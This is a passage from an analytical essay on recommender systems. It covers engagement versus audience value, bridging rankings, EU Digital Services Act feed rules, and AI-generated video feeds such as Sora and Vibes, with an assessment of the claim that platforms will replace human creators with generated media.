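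The inference depends on how strongly engagement correlates with value to the audience. Suppose both follow bell curves across the versions, with a correlation of $\rho$. If a producer makes $n$ versions and keeps the most engaging, that version's expected value to the audience is $\rho\, m_n$ standard deviations above average, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve.

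| Versions tried | Engagement of the winner | Value if $\rho = 0.5$ | Value if $\rho = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +1.54 | +0.77 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | +1.62 | −0.32 |

If engagement is a fairly good guide to value, trying more versions gives audiences better work. But if engagement and value are slightly negatively correlated, as the audit suggests they may be for political posts, each extra version makes the winner a little worse for audiences while its engagement climbs steeply.

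The calculation is probably too optimistic about producers who set out to exploit the formula. They can look for tricks that raise engagement without adding value, such as a deliberate mistake that provokes corrections, and the correlation among ordinary posts is weak evidence about posts like these. Mick reports that X has created labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that its code describes a rule that would give labelled posts no points for predicted replies. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is active, but its existence suggests that X considers the problem real, whether the producers are people or machines.

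### Changing the objective

One remedy is to keep using engagement data but decide from surveys how much weight to give each reaction. Suppose 50% of all viewers say they want more posts like the one they have just seen, compared with 80% of those who liked the post and 35% of those who replied. A platform could then give likes a positive weight and replies a negative one. Milli and colleagues have developed a similar method, which optimises for engagement only where it predicts stated preferences. The platform doesn't need survey answers for every post, only enough to estimate the relationship. That relationship will change as producers learn to get likes from people who don't value their posts, so the platform has to keep surveying users.

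Users could also say directly what they want. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a browser extension that reorders a feed by the values the user has chosen. Epstein warns that this could leave people in an echo chamber of their own values, much like the side effect in Milli's third feed.

Another approach, often called bridging, ranks posts higher when people from different groups approve of them. A team at CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, developed such a ranking for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. It promotes posts that draw positive reactions from people with a range of political views, and demotes posts that are toxic or attract toxic replies.

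In an invented example, post A pleases 60% of people on the left and 5% on the right, while post B pleases 30% and 25%. If the groups are equal in size, A has the higher average approval, 32.5% to 27.5%. If a platform instead ranks posts by the square root of the product of the two rates, B comes first, with 27% to A's 17%.

This rule suits political argument, where hostility between groups is the problem, but it would rank music and fiction poorly. A song that one group loves and everyone else ignores would rank below one that everybody finds tolerable. The experiment with generated animals gave a reason to value such differences in taste. A platform that hosts both politics and art would probably need a different objective for each.

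The European Union has instead given people a way to opt out of recommendations based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Article 38 of its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Under Article 27, platforms must also explain in plain language the main factors that decide what they recommend. If they offer several versions, people must be able to switch easily at any time.

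The law does not require the version without profiling to be chronological or the default. A platform could rank posts by overall popularity and still comply, but this would encourage the cumulative advantage seen in Music Lab. The law requires platforms to offer a choice of feed, but it does not require them to adopt an objective closer to what people value.

Public figures on how many Europeans use this option are scarce. The best indirect evidence that people choose an unranked feed when they can comes from the United States, where Gauthier and colleagues found enough people already using X's chronological feed to run a separate experiment on them. But X opens on its ranked "For You" feed by default, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and many people never change a default. Those who switch late may also get less than they expect, because their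 chronological feed will still show posts from accounts that the ranked feed led them to follow.

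## Meta, OpenAI and Spotify: when the platform supplies what it recommends

X mostly ranks posts that its users write. In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each opened a feed made up only of AI-generated videos. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced Vibes, a feed inside the company's AI assistant app. Five days later, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced Sora, a separate app for making and watching clips.

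In both cases the company supplies the AI tools and ranks the videos, but users type the requests that produce them. Vibes may be a partial exception, because a Meta help page mentions videos from "people and AI profiles", which suggests that some accounts there don't belong to people.

### What Sora promised to rank by

OpenAI was unusually open about its aims for the Sora feed. In *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), it promises to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and to rank posts from people the user has some connection with above posts from strangers. Users could also tell the feed in words what they were in the mood for, so the ranking used their stated preferences directly. According to *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push*, the company said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed.

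The signals it listed were more conventional. They included views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, the author's follower count and how well the author's earlier posts had done. The system could also use a person's ChatGPT history unless they switched this off. Ranking by remixes still rewards engagement, though of a different kind from watch time, and ranking by follower count favours accounts that are already popular. OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the signals, so outsiders couldn't tell how much its stated aims changed the feed.

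Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a harder test in the launch post *Sora 2*. He wrote that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would close the service. OpenAI did close Sora, but not because it had failed this test. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) is dated March 24, six days before any member of the public could have used Sora for six months.

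### How the two feeds fared

Sora had 2 million weekly users within ten days, 70% of whom made videos, according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman and Bill Peebles on Sora's launch* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, says that the app grew to about a million users and then fell to around 500,000. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts monthly users at about 5 million and says that downloads fell from 3.3 million in November to about 1 million in February. The user counts probably differ because they cover different periods of activity, but The Decoder and Sacra both report a decline.

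The Journal attributes the closure mainly to a decision to use scarce computing power for coding and business products, but also to falling use, copyright trouble and worry that low-quality engagement videos would damage OpenAI's brand. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the closure to limited computing power, although its headline says that OpenAI dropped Sora "for the same reason" Altman dropped TikTok. The app stopped working on April 26, 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company wants to bring it back.

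Vibes still seems to be running. Meta began testing it as a separate app in February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). In August, a recently updated Meta help page still explained how to remove videos from it, and no closure has been reported since. Meta said at launch that the feed would become more personalised over time, but did not say what it would optimise for.

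It's hard to say how many people watch Vibes. Daily use of the Meta AI app rose sharply after the launch, but *Meta AI’s app downloads and daily users spiked after launch of ‘Vibes’* notes that the data company Similarweb doesn't claim Vibes caused this. People may have tried the app to compare it with Sora, or because they couldn't get an invitation to Sora.

On Meta's earnings call in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI would add another huge body of content to the posts from friends and creators that Meta already ranks. He expected recommender systems that understand all this material to become more valuable. This is close to step 4 of the argument in the first section, and Zuckerberg would profit if it is right. More value to Meta doesn't necessarily mean more value to viewers or creators, and Meta's later figures don't show whether even Meta has benefited. Briefly's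 *Meta's Planning to Launch a Standalone AI Video App* quotes a report that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app tripled in a year, but this doesn't measure how much anyone watched.

### Spotify's inexpensive background music

A platform can gain from replacing expensive content with cheap content even without AI. In *The Ghosts in the Machine* (Harper's Magazine, January 2025), the journalist Liz Pelly described a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies supplied low-cost tracks, often under invented artist names, for playlists of background music such as ambient and jazz. Former employees told Pelly that managers encouraged playlist editors to use these tracks because Spotify made more money on them. Pelly reported that by 2023 more than 150 playlists consisted almost entirely of these tracks.

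Spotify denied that it encouraged staff to add the tracks, and denied that its editors were unhappy with the programme. When similar reports appeared in 2017, it said that it never created fake artists, owned no rights in the music and paid royalties on everything in its playlists. That reply doesn't contradict Pelly's central point, because a service can pay royalties on every track and still pay less for some than for others.

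The saving can be considerable. Suppose a service earns €100 million and pays €70 million of it to rights holders. If a tenth of plays move to tracks it licenses at half the usual rate, and its contracts let it keep the difference, payments fall by €3.5 million. That cuts royalties by 5% and raises the €30 million the service keeps by about 12%. An ordinary generated song uploaded by an outsider doesn't have this effect if it is paid from the same royalty pool at the same rate, because it reduces what other artists receive and leaves the service's total payments unchanged.

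### Burke and Sylvester's argument

Burke and Sylvester (2024), in *Post-Userist Recommender Systems*, turn this incentive into a general prediction. Their short manifesto can be set out in five steps:

1. For a marketplace in digital goods, the main cost is, in the limit, the share of revenue that goes to creators.
2. Generated media can eliminate that share and replace it with capital investment in software and servers.
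3. Companies that run recommender systems therefore have a reason to shrink the role of creators.
4. If we judge a recommender system only by what it does for the user, a list of recommended works and a set of works generated to the user's taste are indistinguishable.
5. Companies will therefore prefer feeds without creators.

The first premise fits some services much better than others. YouTube shares its advertising revenue with creators, so it could save a lot by replacing their videos. But social networks pay most people nothing for their posts. Burke and Sylvester also count synthetic social media posts as digital goods, yet replacing a free post with a generated one adds a cost. Meta is more likely to have built Vibes to increase viewing, or to find a use for its AI tools, than to pay creators less.

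Sora is the best test of the second premise, and it went badly. The cost was not only a matter of investing once in servers, because every new clip used more computing. At $1 million a day and 500,000 users, OpenAI was spending about $2 per user per day. Sacra's estimate is far higher, at $15 million a day and about $1.30 for each ten-second clip. That would mean more than 11 million clips a day, or over two for every monthly user, which seems a lot. The cost per clip is still useful for a rough calculation, because what matters is how many people watch each one:

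| Viewers per clip | Computing cost of an hour's viewing, per person |
|---|---|
| 1 | $468 |
| 100 | $4.68 |
| 10,000 | $0.05 |

If a platform paid human creators a tenth of a cent per view, an hour of ten-second clips would cost it 36 cents per viewer. Generated clips would be cheaper only if each had more than 1,300 viewers, so they could replace creators' videos in a shared feed but not in a feed made separately for each person. Generating video will get cheaper, but *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* notes that text and images need much less processing power. Replacing creators is therefore already more plausible for stock pictures than for video.

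Burke and Sylvester also underrate how much people care who is in a work or who made it. The main attraction for Sora's early video-makers was a feature that put them and their friends into clips. Disney had agreed to let Sora use characters such as Mickey Mouse and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, but the deal ended when the app did. So even a company with its own generator wanted familiar people and characters, some of which belong to someone who can refuse permission or charge for their use. This protects famous performers and owners of characters more than it protects unknown pianists on study playlists. Spotify's programme worked in genres where many listeners choose a mood and never look at the artist's name.

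People whose likenesses or work attract an audience can also resist. In July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* presented an image model that draws on Instagram for social context. Three days later, Meta withdrew a Muse feature from Instagram after protests from users, the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (Lindsay, 2026, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*).

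A platform that drives away popular creators may lose their fans to a rival, which is a good reason to keep paying them. But Sora's competitors got much of the benefit from its videos. Sherwood News points out that OpenAI designed the app to work smoothly with other feeds, and according to Sacra, people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, which have billions of monthly users. Owning the generator therefore gave OpenAI little control over what people watched. Meta is in a stronger position because people can post from Vibes straight to Instagram and Facebook, where it already controls the ranking.

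Several platforms have moved in the opposite direction from Burke and Sylvester's prediction. YouTube now limits mass-produced videos, Snapchat limits generated clips, and Spotify limits invented artists. These rules show that platforms see a downside to letting generated work take over. But the rules mainly restrain outsiders, and none obviously stops a platform from promoting cheap music that people record for it under invented names.

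Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how one measures what the user gets. If the measure is engagement, Burke and Sylvester have a point, since listeners in Deezer's blind test could rarely tell generated songs from real ones. But most streaming users in Deezer's survey wanted to know when a service recommends generated music. Two songs that sound equally good are not the same to someone who cares where they came from, and a system can account for this while considering only its users.

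The only evidence they cite that companies have begun to replace creators is a 2023 Wired article about AI music and bot listeners on Spotify. That is streaming fraud by outsiders, which is quite different from a platform cutting creators out. Pelly's later reporting supports their claim better. The incentive they describe is real wherever a platform pays by use and the audience doesn't care who made the work. Their argument that this will lead to feeds without creators is much weaker.

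### Choosing a work or making one

In *From Recommendations to Generation*, Manovich (2024) sees generation as the next stage of recommendation. In both, people let software choose for them, whether it fills a feed or selects part of the endless range of images a model could produce. Burke and Sylvester insist that the two are different, because recommendation retrieves something that exists and generation creates something new.

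In symbols, a recommender system looks through a catalogue $C$ for the item with the highest score for user $u$, while a generator $G$ produces a new item $x$ from what it knows about that user:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i \in C} s(u,i) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad x \sim G(\cdot \mid u).$$

On Vibes and Sora, users generated clips that joined a catalogue, and an ordinary recommender system chose which ones to show other users. Neither product was built mainly on the second kind of operation.

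Making a separate video for each person makes it harder to filter out bad ones. When many people will see the same video, a platform can test it on 100 of them and avoid showing a bad one to a million others. When a video is made for one person, the platform gets a reaction only after its whole audience has seen it. The platform can still learn about kinds of videos, since a million one-off clips in 100 styles would give it 10,000 reactions per style on average. But it couldn't use those reactions to find the unusually good clips within a style, which is how favourites emerge from a shared catalogue.

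### Hits when no two people see the same thing

No platform has run a large market in which every item is made for one person, so the effect on hits is conjecture. In Music Lab, a song's earlier downloads drew later visitors to it. A song that only one person hears can't gain listeners this way, so cumulative advantage between individual songs would disappear.

It could return at the level of styles. In the urn model, the red ball and the black ball would now stand for two equally appealing styles, and each clip a person watches would make the generator more likely to use that style next time. If every viewer has a separate urn, all long-run splits are equally likely for each person. Half of viewers would end up with more than three-quarters of their clips in one style purely by luck, so each person's apparent taste would be partly an accident. Across a million viewers, the two styles would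 still come out about even, so there would be no hit.

If the generator instead learns from everyone together, there is only one urn. A single lucky style could take most of the whole population's viewing, even though no two people saw the same clip. Real systems would probably mix the two kinds of learning, and a company could shift the balance without anyone outside noticing. In Music Lab, a researcher could compare a song's download counts across different worlds, but with one-off items there would be no public chart to compare.

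People may not want a feed of made-to-order videos. In Adler's theory of stardom, people enjoy art more when they can discuss it with others who know it, and a clip that nobody else has seen gives them little to discuss. Vibes already lets people send videos to friends and remix what they find. If they did the same with made-to-order videos, the ones they shared could still become hits, but would reach their first audience through friends rather than the ranking.
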